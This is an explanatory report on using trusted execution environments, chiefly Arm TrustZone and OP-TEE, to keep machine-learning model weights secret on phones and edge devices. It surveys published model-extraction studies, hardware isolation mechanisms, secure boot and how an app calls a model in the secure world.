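# Trusted execution environments for protecting machine-learning models on mobile and edge devices

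## What is a trusted execution environment, and whom does it protect a model from?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a computer whose code and data the main operating system cannot read or change. It consists of processor hardware, memory and a small amount of software. Phones already use TEEs for sensitive jobs such as managing cryptographic keys. Researchers have proposed also running a company's machine-learning model inside the TEE of a customer's phone, so that the customer can use the model but cannot copy it. Most of this work builds on TrustZone, a feature of processors designed by Arm. TrustZone splits the processor between a "normal world", which runs Android or Linux and ordinary apps, and a "secure world", which runs a small trusted operating system and its own programs.

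### The model file, and why encrypting it is not enough

A neural network processes an input, such as a photo, in a series of steps called layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with numbers the network learned in training, called weights, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The network uses the same weights for every input but computes new activations each time.

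Developers package a trained network as a file. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, lists what such a file usually contains: the arrangement of the layers, the weights, the operations to perform, the expected form of inputs and outputs, and extras such as a list of labels or a vocabulary. These files vary widely in size. A face detector can take up 60 kilobytes. The language model Llama-3-8B takes up about 8 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, according to *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a design for running language models in TrustZone.

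Companies put these files on phones so that the model can work without a network connection and respond without waiting for a server. The user's photos and messages can also stay on the phone, and the company pays for less server time. But this puts a commercial asset on hardware that somebody else controls.

Encrypting the model file adds little delay but does not protect the weights while the model is running. In *SoK*, an earlier survey that also tested published attacks and defences, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) decrypted a 1-megabyte model on a Pixel 6 phone in 0.02 seconds. Ordinary inference (running the model on an input) needs the actual weights, so the app first decrypts them into ordinary memory, where whoever controls the operating system can read them. Methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers would avoid this step, but Nayan and colleagues judge them far too slow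 for real applications.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) showed that this takes little skill. Its tool, ModelXtractor, uses a standard program called Frida to insert code into a running app. By default, it copies a large block of memory just before the app releases it, when a decrypted model is likely to be complete. It then searches the copy for text such as "conv1", a common name for a layer. If the format is unknown, it looks for a block the same size as the encrypted file. The default method captured 12 of the 15 models that the paper lists individually. The tool also recovered the models from a loan app that had encrypted each one separately, bundled them and encrypted the bundle again.

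With a TEE, the model file stays encrypted in storage and in ordinary memory, and only software inside the TEE decrypts it. In the simplest design, the whole computation also runs there, so an attacker who copies the app's memory gets no weights. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *ASGARD*, a paper on a different kind of phone TEE, that existing TEE designs would have made such attacks impossible if app makers had used them.

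That protection depends on the TEE's trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must be free of exploitable flaws for it to work. "Trusted" here means relied upon, not shown to be safe. Any code added to the trusted computing base may introduce a flaw. Duy, Noh and colleagues (2021), in *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments*, compare the trusted computing bases of two common TEEs. For Intel's SGX, used mainly in servers, it consists of the processor and the protected program. For TrustZone, it also includes the secure world's operating system and the other software running there.

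### Who the attacker is

A model on a phone may need protection from the phone's owner, whereas most phone security protects the owner from other people. Duy and colleagues treat the owners of the model, the input data and the computing platform as three parties with separate interests. On a phone, the customer usually owns both the data and the platform, while a company owns the model, and the customer may have no reason to help that company.

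A phone owner who wants the model's weights can install the app on a phone prepared for the attack, take over its operating system and retry as often as needed. Huang and colleagues consider this attack practical, and treat spying on a model while it runs on another person's phone as a stronger assumption about the attacker's abilities. A malicious app faces this harder task because Android normally stops one app from reading another's memory, so the app must first exploit a flaw in the operating system. An attacker who has compromised the operating system can read all ordinary memory, and can also try to make other hardware on the chip copy memory for them.

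For a TEE designer, these cases mostly reduce to the assumption that the attacker controls the main operating system and every app running on it. Moon and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both make this assumption, and both exclude attackers who physically tamper with the hardware. Wang and colleagues also exclude side channels, which leak information through timing, power use and similar effects, and attacks that only stop the model from working.

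Excluding physical attacks is reasonable when the attacker is a malicious app, but harder to justify when the attacker is the device's owner, who has physical access to the hardware. Few owners have the skill to carry out such an attack, but that offers little protection because a model's customers generally receive the same weights, so one successful extraction is enough. Sun and colleagues found the same encrypted model, used to check that a live person is in front of the camera, in 81 different apps.

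### What the attacker gains

The direct loss is commercial. Sun and colleagues report that Face++, a Chinese supplier of face-recognition software, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that works offline. They also estimated that a thief would save $772,040 by not having to develop a model. Of that, $725,000 is a year's salary for five engineers, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed team. Wang and colleagues say that developing a language model may cost millions of dollars. Sun and colleagues' app study also found some signs of actual misuse, in the form of 60 cases where different companies shared one model licence. In one of these cases, 12 companies used the same licence.

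Knowing a model's weights also helps an attacker carry out other attacks. Attackers are usually classed by their level of access. One with white-box access can see the model's weights and internal values, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read the outputs. An attacker can also have partial access, for example when a design leaves some layers exposed.

One of these attacks, membership inference, determines whether a particular record was used to train a model. It exploits the fact that models tend to behave a little differently on examples they have already seen, for instance by giving more confident answers. If a model was trained on the records of patients with some disease, learning that a person's record was included reveals something about that person's health. A related attack, model inversion, tries to reconstruct training examples. Neither attack strictly requires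 the weights, but white-box access gives the attacker more information. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 61 attack and defence papers, lists one membership attack with 92 percent accuracy on five datasets for recognising human activities.

The other attack is to construct an adversarial example, an input that makes the model give a wrong answer. With the weights, an attacker can calculate how each small change to an image would affect the model's output, then make the changes with the largest effect. Model files for phones usually don't support this calculation, since the app never trains the model, but Huang and colleagues describe a tool called REOM that converts them back into a form that does.

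Sun and colleagues worry most about identity checks. They counted more than 100 banking and loan apps that use models on the device. They describe how a thief could study a stolen face-recognition model and then apply for loans in other people's names. The scenario is hypothetical, but the type of model it involves is common. Of the apps with models on the device, 872, or 59 percent, used one to check that the user was a live person.

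Hiding a model's weights makes the model harder to fool, but attackers can still fool it without seeing them. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list a black-box attack, GenDroid, that succeeded 99.12 percent of the time using 77 queries, and another that succeeded 66.6 percent of the time against ten real apps.

An attacker with only black-box access can also copy a model approximately by sending it many inputs, recording the answers and training a new model on the pairs. This surrogate model behaves nearly like the original, although its weights may be quite different. Nayan and colleagues credit Tramèr and colleagues with the first such attack through a public prediction service, and note that it can work even if the service returns only a label with no measure of confidence. A later attack, Knockoff Nets, works without knowledge of the original model's type or training data.

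No TEE stops this, because the app must send inputs to the model and receive its outputs. At most, a TEE can limit the attacker to black-box access.

How much that helps depends on how hard it is in practice to copy a model by querying it, and there is little evidence from phones. Most experiments use standard image collections such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small photos). Nayan and colleagues tried to run ML-Doctor, a toolkit for these attacks, on eight models from real apps, but none would load. With the toolkit's original test models, they reproduced accuracies of 92 to 94 percent. They also doubt that the attack is practical on small devices, because about 10,000 queries would noticeably increase power use and might alert a defender. That objection seems weak when the attacker owns the phone. Defenders can give misleading answers to queries that look unusual, but an attacker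 who sends ordinary photos may not trigger this defence.

### How many models have any protection

The most cited count, by Sun and colleagues, covered 46,753 Android apps, 12,711 of them from Google Play and the rest from two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. A tool called ModelXRay unpacked each app and looked for machine-learning software and model files. To tell whether a file was encrypted, it measured how random the contents looked, since encrypted data looks almost perfectly random.

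The tool found 1,468 apps with models on the device. In 602 of them, or 41 percent, the models had no encryption at all, so that stealing one took no more than downloading and unpacking the app. Google Play did worse than the Chinese stores: only 26 percent of its apps with models protected them, against 66 percent on 360 Mobile Assistant. Counting model files instead of apps gives a bleaker picture, with 4,254 of 6,522 unprotected. (The paper prints this as 77 percent, but the division gives 65.)

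The researchers then tried ModelXtractor on 82 apps with encrypted models. Many would not run far enough to trigger the model, often because they required a local phone number or bank account. The team triggered the model in 29 apps and extracted it from 18 of them. The paper's headline figure of 66 percent refers to these 29 apps, although 18 out of 29 is 62 percent. Because the rate covers only apps the team could get working, it does not show that the tool could extract two thirds of all encrypted models. The models from those 18 apps were reused, so their extraction affected 347 apps in the collection.

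Nayan and colleagues repeated the first part of the study on about 210,000 Android app packages dating from 2020 onwards. They could extract 48.81 percent of the models in plain form, or 33.83 percent after removing duplicates, and found that the rate rose over the period. Unprotected models thus remained common, although these figures are not directly comparable with the 41 percent, which counts apps from a different mix of stores.

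Evidence on encrypted models is more mixed. Nayan and colleagues ran ModelXtractor on ten encrypted models and recovered none in usable form. Some apps resisted the inserted code, and others never started their models or required accounts that the team could not open. *THEMIS* (2025), a paper on watermarking models inside apps, reports that the same approach missed nearly half of the encrypted models in a small pilot. Encryption evidently stops some unsophisticated attempts, but several of these failures came from the difficulty of operating the apps, which a more patient attacker could overcome.

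*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,137 model files and bundles that Apple ships as part of its operating systems, rather than in apps, and found readable weights in 368 of them. The total includes copies of the same model for different devices. The researchers judged each data block from a small sample and counted 281 blocks as readable. For 43 of those, the only samples that suggested readability contained numbers that did not vary, which is weaker evidence. Excluding them leaves 238. Apple may not regard all of these weights as secret, so the count measures exposure and does not prove that a protection failed.

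Moon and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the proposed TEE designs "have not seen adoption in practice". They blame TrustZone's small memory, its lack of access to the chips that speed up neural networks, and the work of adapting those chips' software to the secure world. The replies that Sun and colleagues got from app vendors also suggest little adoption. Of the 12 companies they contacted, five answered, and two of those said they had no practical way to protect their models. One of the two was waiting for suitable hardware. In July 2026 Huang and colleagues still found no widely adopted system that lets phone developers run models in a TEE without special effort.

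On October 7, 2026, Google introduced Android on-device AI seal, or AISeal, which runs AI workloads in a protected virtual machine isolated from the main operating system. Ang and Jiang (2026) write in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* that it is meant to keep personal data safe even if an attacker takes over the whole operating system. A model vendor would want this kind of isolation, but AISeal is meant to protect the phone's user, which is a different goal from hiding a company's weights from that user.

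## How does TrustZone keep the secure world apart from the normal world?

The two TrustZone worlds usually share processor cores and memory chips. The hardware keeps them apart by labelling every memory access as secure or non-secure and blocking non-secure accesses to memory and devices that belong to the secure world.

### How the processor labels memory accesses

At any moment, each processor core is in either a secure or a non-secure state, determined by the NS bit in a control register. Only the secure monitor, the most privileged software on the chip, can change this bit. When a core reads or writes memory, it sends the address with a signal that marks the access as secure or non-secure. Arm's TrustZone guide, *Learn the architecture* (2020), compares this signal to an extra address bit.

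An attacker who takes over Android still can't forge the signal that marks a memory access as secure. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones using page tables that the operating system maintains. In the non-secure state, this translation always produces a non-secure physical address, whatever the operating system writes in its tables. In the secure state, a bit in each page-table entry chooses between secure and non-secure memory, so software in the secure world can reach both.

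The processor's caches, which hold copies of recently used memory, also label each entry as secure or non-secure. If a cache holds secure data from address 0x8000, a non-secure read of 0x8000 will not match it. The two worlds' data still compete for space in the cache, and the resulting delays are one source of side channels.

### What runs at each privilege level

Arm processors have four privilege levels, which Arm calls exception levels and numbers from EL0 (least privileged) to EL3 (most privileged).

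| Level | Normal world | Secure world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EL0 | Ordinary apps | Trusted applications |
| EL1 | The Android or Linux kernel | The trusted operating system's kernel |
| EL2 | A hypervisor, which runs virtual machines | On some chips, a manager that divides the secure world into partitions |
| EL3 | None | The secure monitor and other firmware |

The secure world originally had no EL2, because designers saw no need for several virtual machines there. Arm added it as an option in version 8.4 of its architecture. By then, some trusted services worked only with a particular trusted operating system, so a device might need more than one. Chip makers also wanted to move some firmware out of EL3 to a level with fewer privileges. Software at secure EL2 can create partitions that cannot access each other's memory.

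A core must go through the secure monitor to switch between Linux and the trusted operating system. It enters the monitor when a kernel executes a secure monitor call instruction or when an interrupt arrives. The monitor changes the NS bit and swaps the contents of the registers, which hold the values the core is working on. The two worlds share most registers, so without the swap, values from a secure computation would still be in them when Linux resumed.

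### How the chip guards memory and devices

The processor labels each access as secure or non-secure, and other components on the chip allow or block it based on that label. For main memory, that component is the TrustZone address space controller (TZASC), which sits in front of the memory chips and holds a short list of address ranges with a security setting for each. It blocks any non-secure access to a secure range. Only secure software can change the list, so here too an attacker who controls Android can't remove the protection.

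Arm lists nine ranges for its TZC-400 controller, while Wang and colleagues count eight. They may differ on whether to count the default range, since the chip maker Microchip documents its controller as having up to eight programmable ranges plus a default one.

Each range must be an unbroken block of physical memory. An operating system normally allocates memory in small pages wherever there is room, so after a while few large unbroken blocks remain. Wang and colleagues note that existing TEEs therefore typically reserve their secure memory when the device starts, which makes it unavailable to Android even when no trusted application needs it.

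The address space controller filters requests that pass through the processor chip, but TrustZone does not require data in the memory chips to be encrypted, so someone with the right equipment may be able to read it directly. Memory inside the processor chip is harder to reach, but Arm says there is usually a couple of hundred kilobytes of it, which other secure software must also use as working space.

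TrustZone also restricts access to devices such as fingerprint readers. Software controls a device by reading and writing registers at particular memory addresses. A TrustZone protection controller (TZPC) stops non-secure software from using the registers of any device assigned to the secure world. Some assignments are fixed when the chip is designed, and secure software can set others at start-up. Phone makers normally assign the neural processing unit, the chip's accelerator for neural networks, to the normal world, where camera and photo apps use it. A model in the secure world therefore has to run on the ordinary processor cores.

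### Where interrupts go

Devices signal the processor through interrupts, for example when a timer expires or a block of data arrives. If Linux handled the interrupts of secure devices, it could interfere with those devices. Arm's interrupt controller therefore assigns each interrupt source to one of three groups: one for the firmware at EL3, one for the rest of the secure world and one for the normal world. Only secure software can change these assignments.

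*Core*, part of the documentation for the open-source trusted operating system OP-TEE, describes how the system switches between worlds to handle interrupts. If a secure interrupt arrives while Linux is running, the secure monitor saves Linux's state and switches to OP-TEE, which handles the interrupt and returns control to Linux. If an interrupt for Linux arrives during a secure computation, OP-TEE saves its work and calls the monitor to switch to Linux. The secure computation continues only when Linux makes another call to resume it.

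Linux decides when an OP-TEE computation runs, because OP-TEE has no scheduler of its own and ties each secure task to the Linux thread that requested it. Arm acknowledges that this may seem odd, since untrusted software can stop trusted software from running, but argues that stopping a service does not reveal its secrets. For instance, an attacker could prevent a protected film from playing without obtaining the film. Similarly, a hostile Linux kernel can refuse to run a model but does not get the weights by doing so.

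### Devices that read memory by themselves

Many devices use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write memory without the processor copying the data for them. A graphics processor, for example, fetches images itself after a driver tells it where they are. The processor's page tables do not apply to these accesses, which gives an attacker another possible route to secure memory. An attacker who controls Linux could tell a device to copy the secure world's memory into an ordinary buffer.

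To prevent this, the chip must also label accesses from devices correctly. Some devices send the right label themselves, but many older designs send none or always send the same one. A chip designer can permanently wire such a device to one kind of memory, or add registers that let secure software choose its label at start-up. The address space controller then checks the device's accesses as it checks the processor's. Microchip's design has one filter for the processor and four for the other parts of the chip that can access memory.

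A more flexible option is to translate the addresses that devices use, just as the processor translates those that programs use. An input–output memory management unit (IOMMU), which Arm calls a system memory management unit, does this by looking up each address in a page table. A device cannot reach memory that has no entry in the table.

### How a hypervisor can hide memory

Some designs covered later protect memory with a hypervisor and a second layer of address translation instead of relying only on the address space controller. With one layer, the operating system's page tables translate a program's virtual address directly into a physical one. When there is a second layer, those tables produce an intermediate address, which the operating system treats as physical. The processor then translates the intermediate address into a physical one using stage-2 page tables, which the hypervisor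 controls.

Suppose an app's data is in page 40 of memory, as Linux numbers it, and the stage-2 table maps that page to physical page 912. If the hypervisor deletes the entry for page 40, and no other entry maps to page 912, Linux can no longer reach the data, even if it rewrites its own page tables.

A second set of address translation tables lets a hypervisor protect scattered 4-kilobyte pages, whereas the address space controller needs a few unbroken blocks. Translation is slower, however, because the processor must search both sets of tables for any translation it has not cached. Wang and colleagues ran the Geekbench benchmark with 4-kilobyte pages and found that ordinary apps slowed by 2.0 percent on average and 9.8 percent at most. Larger pages reduce the slowdown, but the researchers found that most memory fell back to small pages once they had allocated space for a language model.

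The average slowdown seems small for the flexibility the method provides. But Wang and colleagues rejected the method for their own design, partly because it slows every app while the protection is on.

They also object that stage-2 tables restrict the processor but not DMA by other devices, so the hypervisor or the secure monitor must also control which memory those devices can reach. It can check every change to the IOMMU's tables or inspect the commands that Linux sends to devices. Either approach slows the normal world somewhat and adds code to the trusted computing base. Moon and colleagues built ASGARD on protected KVM, an Arm hypervisor that requires every device capable of DMA to sit behind an IOMMU.

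### Secure boot

Software sets up many of these protections each time the device starts. An attacker who could replace that software could simply leave secure memory open. Secure boot is meant to prevent this by having each piece of start-up software check the next before running it. Arm describes a typical sequence:

1. The processor starts with code in read-only memory inside the chip. Nothing checks this code, but an attacker cannot rewrite it.
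2. This code loads the next program from flash storage and checks its digital signature, which shows that the manufacturer issued it and that nobody has altered it since.
3. The second program sets up main memory, then loads and checks the trusted operating system and the first software for the normal world.

To check a signature, the device needs the manufacturer's public key. Storing the full key permanently inside the chip is relatively expensive, so manufacturers often store only its hash, a short fingerprint of the key. The key can then sit in ordinary flash storage, because the device can hash it and compare the result with the stored hash before using it. If an attacker substitutes another key, the hashes won't match.

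Software with a valid signature can still have flaws. If version 3 has a known flaw and version 4 fixes it, an attacker might reinstall version 3, whose signature is still genuine. Devices can block this with a counter that goes up with each update and never goes down, rejecting software with an older version number. Flaws in the start-up programs themselves are a separate problem, and attackers have used them to break the chain of trust on real phones.

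The manufacturer decides how a device responds to a failed check. If the second program fails the check, the device usually will not start. If the trusted operating system fails, the phone may start without its secure services. If Android fails, the manufacturer may let it run but withhold services such as playing protected films. A model vendor could in principle ask for the same policy, so that the model would not run on a phone with a modified operating system.

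The chip also stores a random secret key. The overview of phone TEEs in *Trusted Hart for Mobile RISC-V Security* (2022) describes how the secure world derives its other keys from this one. The secret key is different on each device, so extracting one phone's key does not unlock files encrypted for another. This protects a model vendor less, since a thief needs only one copy of the weights.

Manufacturers must also disable the connections engineers use to debug a chip, since an outside debugger could otherwise inspect the secure world. Arm chips have separate controls for debugging each world, and a manufacturer can permanently disable debugging in both by blowing fuses before the device ships.

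### What the secure world can do to everyone else

Software in the secure world can also read normal memory, so a trusted application can take a photo or a prompt from an ordinary buffer and run a model on it. But with the same access, a flaw in the secure world can expose the whole phone. *It's TEEtime* (2022), a proposal to give users more control over their phones, cites attacks that exploited a trusted application and then compromised Android.

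Trusted applications run at EL0, and the trusted operating system isolates them from one another, much as Android isolates ordinary apps. An attacker who exploits a flaw in one trusted application therefore usually needs a second flaw to take over the trusted operating system. On a chip with secure EL2, partitions can add another barrier.

Phone owners still have to trust whoever writes the secure world's most privileged software to leave their messages alone, and model vendors have to trust the same people to keep model weights secret. This trust is needed even when models are protected outside the secure world. Moon and colleagues put their models in virtual machines in the normal world, but include the secure world in their trusted computing base because its privileged software can read the virtual machines and the hypervisor.

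### Who may install a trusted application

A typical Android phone has about 20 to 40 trusted applications, according to *Trusted Hart for Mobile RISC-V Security*. They handle jobs such as fingerprint checks, payments and protected video. Manufacturers have good reason to restrict who can add more, because a flaw in any one could affect the entire phone.

The strictest policy is to accept no outside code. Android's *Trusty TEE* states that Trusty, the trusted operating system Google offers to phone makers, does not support third-party applications. A single party develops all the trusted applications and packages them with the operating system in one signed file, which the phone checks at start-up.

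OP-TEE is more flexible. It checks a trusted application's signature before loading it, so the application can be an ordinary file in the normal world's storage (OP-TEE, *Trusted Applications*). At first, every trusted application on a device had to be signed with the same private key. To update its own application, a company needed access to that key or to someone who held it, and an attacker who obtained the key could have replaced any trusted application on the device. OP-TEE version 3.20, released in January 2023, introduced subkeys, which *Subkeys in OP-TEE part I* (Wiklander, 2024) presents as a way for several companies to sign their own applications. If a subkey leaks, only the applications signed with it are at risk.

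Subkeys would suit a model vendor with its own trusted application, but the vendor would still need approval from whoever controls the root key. Manufacturers also have to replace the default key. According to OP-TEE's build instructions, the standard setup signs applications with a private test key distributed with the source code, so anyone could sign a trusted application for a product that still accepted that key.

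Independent developers can rarely put their own code in TrustZone. *LEAP* (2021), a design meant to make TEEs easier for app developers to use, observes that they must seek vendors' cooperation to do so. There are many vendors to approach, as *Three-Body Problem* (Dong, Liu and Yu, 2024) identified 17 different TEEs for smartphones. Most support a common programming standard from the industry body GlobalPlatform, which makes it easier to adapt an application to several phones but does not give a developer permission to install it.

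Dong and colleagues also examined 10,339 Android apps, including 3,990 malicious ones, to see how they use TEEs. About 97 percent of the legitimate apps contained calls to Android services that can use the TEE. Their code search matched loosely, so the figure probably includes apps that never make such a call. They looked for direct calls to a TEE in only part of the collection and found none.

Android's built-in services let apps use specific functions, mainly storing cryptographic keys and checking fingerprints or faces. None of the services in the study runs a developer's model. An app can use one of them to protect the key to an encrypted model, but the decrypted weights are still placed in ordinary memory.

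### TrustZone on microcontrollers

Sensors, appliances and other small devices often use Arm's Cortex-M processors, which have a different form of TrustZone. *TrustZone Technology for the Armv8-M Architecture* (Arm, 2016) describes this design, which is for chips that must save power and respond quickly to interrupts. The design has the same two worlds and the same one-way access to memory, but no secure monitor.

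On these chips, the address of the code a core is running determines its world. The core is in the secure state if that address is in secure memory, and in the non-secure state otherwise. The chip's designer can fix the division of memory in hardware, and secure software can adjust it using up to eight programmable regions. Arm's *TrustZone Technology Microcontroller System Hardware Design Concepts* (2023) describes how the chip attaches a security label to each memory access. A gate in front of each memory or device then checks the label before letting the access through.

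A program in the normal world enters the secure world with an ordinary function call. The call must land on an instruction called a secure gateway, which marks a permitted entry point. If the program jumps anywhere else in secure memory, the processor raises a fault. This prevents an attacker from jumping into the middle of a secure function to skip the checks at its start.

A gateway instruction is stored as a number, like all other instructions, and a large block of ordinary data, such as model weights, could easily contain the same number by chance. The processor therefore accepts gateways only in regions that secure software has marked as "non-secure callable". Developers normally put only a table of entry points in these regions and keep weights and other data elsewhere.

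Entering the secure world this way takes only one extra instruction. Interrupts are also quick, because the processor itself does work that software does on a phone. If an interrupt for the normal world arrives during a secure computation, the processor saves the secure register values in secure memory, clears the registers and goes straight to the normal world's handler.

The number of entry points is unlimited, and the developer of each secure function must make sure that callers cannot misuse it. Suppose a function reads an image from an address that the caller supplies and returns a processed copy. An attacker could supply the address of the model's weights instead, and the function, which has access to secure memory, might return them. Cortex-M processors have an instruction that lets the function check whether the whole address range lies in non-secure memory, but the developer has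 to remember to use it.

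## How does an app in the normal world call a model in the secure world?

A program on a microcontroller can enter the secure world with a function call, but an app on a phone has to go through the Linux kernel, the secure monitor and the trusted operating system. This section follows one request from a photo-labeling app through OP-TEE, chosen because its code and documentation are public.

### Opening a session and handing over the photo

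The app is the client, and the model runs inside a trusted application. They communicate through GlobalPlatform's standard interface. The client first opens a context, which connects it to the TEE as a whole, and then a session, which connects it to one trusted application. It selects the application by its UUID, an identifying number that the developer chose when building it. The client can then send commands, each containing some parameters and a number that identifies the function to run, such as "classify". It can send any number of commands in one session (Amacher and Schiavoni, 2019, *On The Performance of ARM TrustZone*), so an app that labels photos all day needs to open a session only once.

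A photo is too large to fit in the processor's registers, so the client passes it in shared memory. *Confidential Deep Learning* (VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues, 2019), a paper on running secret models on untrusted devices, describes how Linux allocates a buffer in ordinary memory and OP-TEE maps it into the trusted application's address space, so that both programs can use it. Linux can also read the buffer, so the trusted application must never put decrypted weights there.

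Shared memory can be small. Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020), in *DarkneTZ*, ran parts of neural networks in TrustZone on a HiKey 960 development board, which had 2 megabytes of shared memory. That is plenty for one photo, since a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, takes about 150 kilobytes at one byte per colour value.

Linux can also change the buffer while the trusted application is using it. For example, an attacker could change the image's stated width after the application has checked that it is safe but before the application uses it, making the check worthless. The application can avoid this by first copying the input into secure memory, then checking and using the copy.

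### The secure monitor call, step by step

Once the photo is in the buffer, the client sends its "classify" command. The Linux kernel's *OP-TEE (Open Portable Trusted Execution Environment)* page describes the Linux side of what follows, and OP-TEE's own documentation describes the rest:

1. The client's library passes the command to the OP-TEE driver in the Linux kernel. The driver prepares a message that describes the command and its buffers, then executes a secure monitor call.
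2. The processor switches to the secure monitor. The monitor saves Linux's register values and restores the ones the secure world had when it last ran. It leaves a few registers alone, because they carry the parameters of the call.
3. The monitor passes control to OP-TEE, with interrupts blocked. OP-TEE assigns the request a trusted thread, which stores the state of the computation so that OP-TEE can pause and resume it. OP-TEE then allows interrupts again.
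4. OP-TEE passes the command to the trusted application, which reads the photo, runs the model and writes the label to shared memory.
5. OP-TEE executes a secure monitor call of its own. The monitor saves the secure world's registers and restores Linux's, and the driver returns the result to the client.

OP-TEE also has "fast" calls, which run without a trusted thread and keep interrupts blocked until they finish. These suit very short jobs. A model run this way would keep its processor core from doing anything else until it finished.

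A trusted application normally has only one thread, so a classification uses a single core even if the phone has eight. TZ-LLM, Wang and colleagues' design for language models, works around this by pairing each extra thread in the trusted application with a "shadow" thread in the client. When Linux runs a shadow thread, that thread makes a secure monitor call to start or resume its partner. Linux's ordinary scheduler can thus spread the model's work over several cores.

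### How the secure world gets files

The trusted application also needs the model's weights, which are usually in a file. OP-TEE relies on Linux to read files from storage, so it has to send Linux a request. It pauses the trusted thread and returns to Linux through the monitor, with a return value that indicates a request rather than a finished command.

The Linux driver handles some requests itself and forwards the others to tee-supplicant, a helper program that runs in the normal world. To read a file, tee-supplicant fetches the encrypted contents and places them in shared memory. The driver then makes another secure monitor call, and OP-TEE resumes the thread. The client waits until its original command finishes. One command can therefore cause many switches between worlds, depending on how often the trusted application needs something from Linux.

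Loading a large model from storage can leave a core idle for a long time. In TZ-LLM, the trusted application sends its file requests to the client, which starts each read without waiting for the previous one to finish. Meanwhile, the processor can decrypt weights that have already arrived or run the layers that use them.

### False answers from Linux

An attacker who controls Linux also controls its responses to these requests. In an Iago attack, an untrusted operating system returns false results to a trusted program to make it misbehave. For example, it might return a damaged file that could cause the program to mishandle it and reveal a secret. Encrypting the weights keeps Linux from reading them, but the trusted side must still check whatever Linux returns.

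Wang and colleagues identify four kinds of request that expose TZ-LLM to these attacks, and give a defence for each.

| What the secure world needs from Linux | What a hostile Linux could do | Defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More memory | Return an unsuitable address | Accept only memory directly next to the block already allocated |
| Part of the model file | Return altered data | Verify a checksum of the data |
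| Processor time for several threads | Run the threads in the wrong order | Keep the locks that enforce the order in the secure world |
| Time on the neural processing unit | Start an unauthorised job, or repeat or reorder jobs | Check that the job is waiting to run and that its sequence number is correct |

TZ-LLM enlarges its secure memory by moving the end of a protected range. Without the memory check, the trusted operating system could accept a block from Linux that lies outside the enlarged range, and the trusted application could then decrypt weights into memory that Linux can read.

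A checksum detects tampering with data only if the attacker cannot replace the checksum too. Mo and colleagues encrypt their protected layers with AES-GCM, which also produces an authentication tag. If an attacker changes the data, the tag no longer matches, and computing a new one requires the secret key.

Some information from the normal world is harder to verify. OP-TEE can get the current time from Linux, for example, but a vendor that licenses a model for one year should not rely on it, because the phone's owner could set the clock back. Amacher and Schiavoni note that recent Arm processors include a secure clock, which would avoid the problem.

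### Where the keys come from

The model file stays in storage that Linux controls, so its secrecy depends on the key that decrypts it. OP-TEE's *Secure storage* documentation describes a chain of three keys for protecting files. The first, the Secure Storage Key, is specific to the device, and OP-TEE derives it from the chip's identifier and a secret hardware key.

OP-TEE uses the device's key to compute a separate key for each trusted application:

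application key = HMAC-SHA256(device key, application's UUID)

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function that combines a secret key with other data. Knowing an application's UUID is not enough to compute its key, because the result also depends on the device key, which OP-TEE keeps in secure memory. OP-TEE also generates a random key for each file. It encrypts the file with this key, encrypts the key with the application's key, and stores the encrypted file and the encrypted key. When the application opens the file, OP-TEE decrypts the file's key, uses it to decrypt the file, and gives the application the contents.

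OP-TEE (2018) explains that the encrypted files appear in Linux as numbered files in the folder /data/tee. OP-TEE also keeps a tree of hashes for each file to detect changes. But an attacker could copy the entire storage and restore it later, and every hash would still match. For example, if a vendor sold 100 classifications and the trusted application kept the count in a file, the device's owner could use all 100 and then restore the old copy. OP-TEE can prevent this with the Replay Protected Memory Block, an area of some flash storage chips designed to reject old data.

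These keys are secret only if the device key is secret. VanNostrand and colleagues point out that the Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap computer used in many TrustZone experiments, lacks both secure hardware for storing keys and an address space controller. Amacher and Schiavoni used OP-TEE's default device key in their tests on this board. Such experiments can measure how long operations take, but a product with the same setup would not protect a model from the device's owner.

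### How a model reaches the phone

A vendor can keep a model outside secure storage if the model is encrypted. TZ-LLM stores the encrypted model in an ordinary file and keeps the model key beside it in flash storage, encrypted under a key that the hardware protects. Only the trusted operating system can decrypt the model key, and it releases the key only to the trusted application that runs the language model.

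DarkneTZ uses a similar arrangement for networks split between the two worlds. The client loads the unprotected layers into normal memory. When it reaches the encrypted layers, it passes them to the trusted application, which decrypts them with a key from secure storage.

The vendor still has to get the first secret onto the phone. Mo and colleagues expect the phone's manufacturer to install the protected layers. They also propose, but did not build, a way to send the layers over the internet. The phone and the vendor's server would use a variant of SIGMA, a protocol in which two parties prove their identities and agree on a temporary encryption key. Someone who recorded the exchange and later stole the parties' permanent keys could not decrypt it.

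Remote attestation lets a server check a phone's software before sending it anything secret. In a typical scheme, the server sends the phone a random number. The TEE combines this number with hashes of its software and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The server verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software versions it accepts. An attacker cannot reuse an old reply, because it would contain the wrong random number. The server then encrypts the model so that only that TEE can read it.

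VanNostrand and colleagues also consider attestation necessary, and recommend a different key for every combination of model and device. With a large model, the vendor would have to encrypt an 8-gigabyte file again for each phone. It could instead encrypt the file once and send every phone the same model key, encrypted separately for each, but a leak of that key would affect every phone.

Attestation lets the vendor check which software a phone loaded, but an attacker might exploit a flaw in that software after the phone has hashed it. *PDRIMA* (2025) adds integrity checks to OP-TEE that continue while the system runs. At start-up, the added code records hashes of OP-TEE's kernel and built-in services for later comparison, which standard OP-TEE does not do. Recording them increased OP-TEE's start-up time from 285 to 376 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a delay that matters little on a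 device that rarely restarts.

OP-TEE normally starts before Linux, but one option lets Linux load it afterwards. According to the Linux kernel documentation, an attacker could then replace the OP-TEE file and take over the secure world, unless secure boot also checks the Linux kernel and the file system that holds the OP-TEE file. A model vendor has good reason to refuse devices that use this option without those checks.

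### What one call costs

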